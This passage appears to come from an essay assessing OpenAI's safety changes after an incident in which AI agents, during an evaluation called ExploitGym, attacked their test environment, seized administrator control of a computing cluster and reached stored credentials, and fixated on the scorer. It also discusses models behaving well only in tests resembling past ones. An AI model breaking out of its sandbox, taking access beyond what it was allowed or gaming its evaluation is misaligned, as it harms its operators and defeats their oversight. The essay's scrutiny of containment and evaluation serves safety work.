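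OpenAI's decision to test models earlier is also hard to explain as reassurance, because results on unreleased models have almost no audience. The company plans to run alignment evaluations throughout a model's development, including for models it will never sell, and to set thresholds of bad behaviour at which staff must step in during training. It has also written an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks its surroundings during ExploitGym, a hazard its tests did not cover before July.

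Securing the test environment would probably not be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls focusing solely on that a "losing battle". She was surprised by how obsessively the agents thought about the scorer. If she is right, the changes to training matter more than the new sandboxes. Their success is also harder to check, because a model trained on the lessons of July may behave well only in tests that resemble what happened then.

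There is less reason to think a change is sincere when it mostly produces documents. OpenAI now has safety cases, and a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes its new embedded assessors' work on models in training and internal use as "complementing" them. Writing a safety case can force people to notice that the sandbox shares a service with the internet. A safety case can also fail like the Nimrod's, which was written by people who began with the belief that the aircraft was safe. The assessors could likewise detect hazards or only provide reassurance, especially since researchers told NPR that their access is narrower than OpenAI had promised.

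OpenAI also has its own reason to make these repairs. The agents took administrator control of one of its computing clusters and reached the credentials stored there, so the company would want to prevent a repeat even if nobody else ever heard about it. This self-interest is a good reason to expect the new containment to be real, but it doesn't apply to dangers that fall mostly on other people, such as a model that helps a stranger make a weapon.

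Much of the plan was still unfinished when OpenAI published it in August. The company said it "is developing" tools to shut down evaluations quickly and a severity scale for deciding when to escalate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants all developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers. For OpenAI, the most useful entries in such a log would be the alerts that were not followed by an incident, including how many there were, how many runs staff stopped because of them, and how many runs staff allowed to continue.
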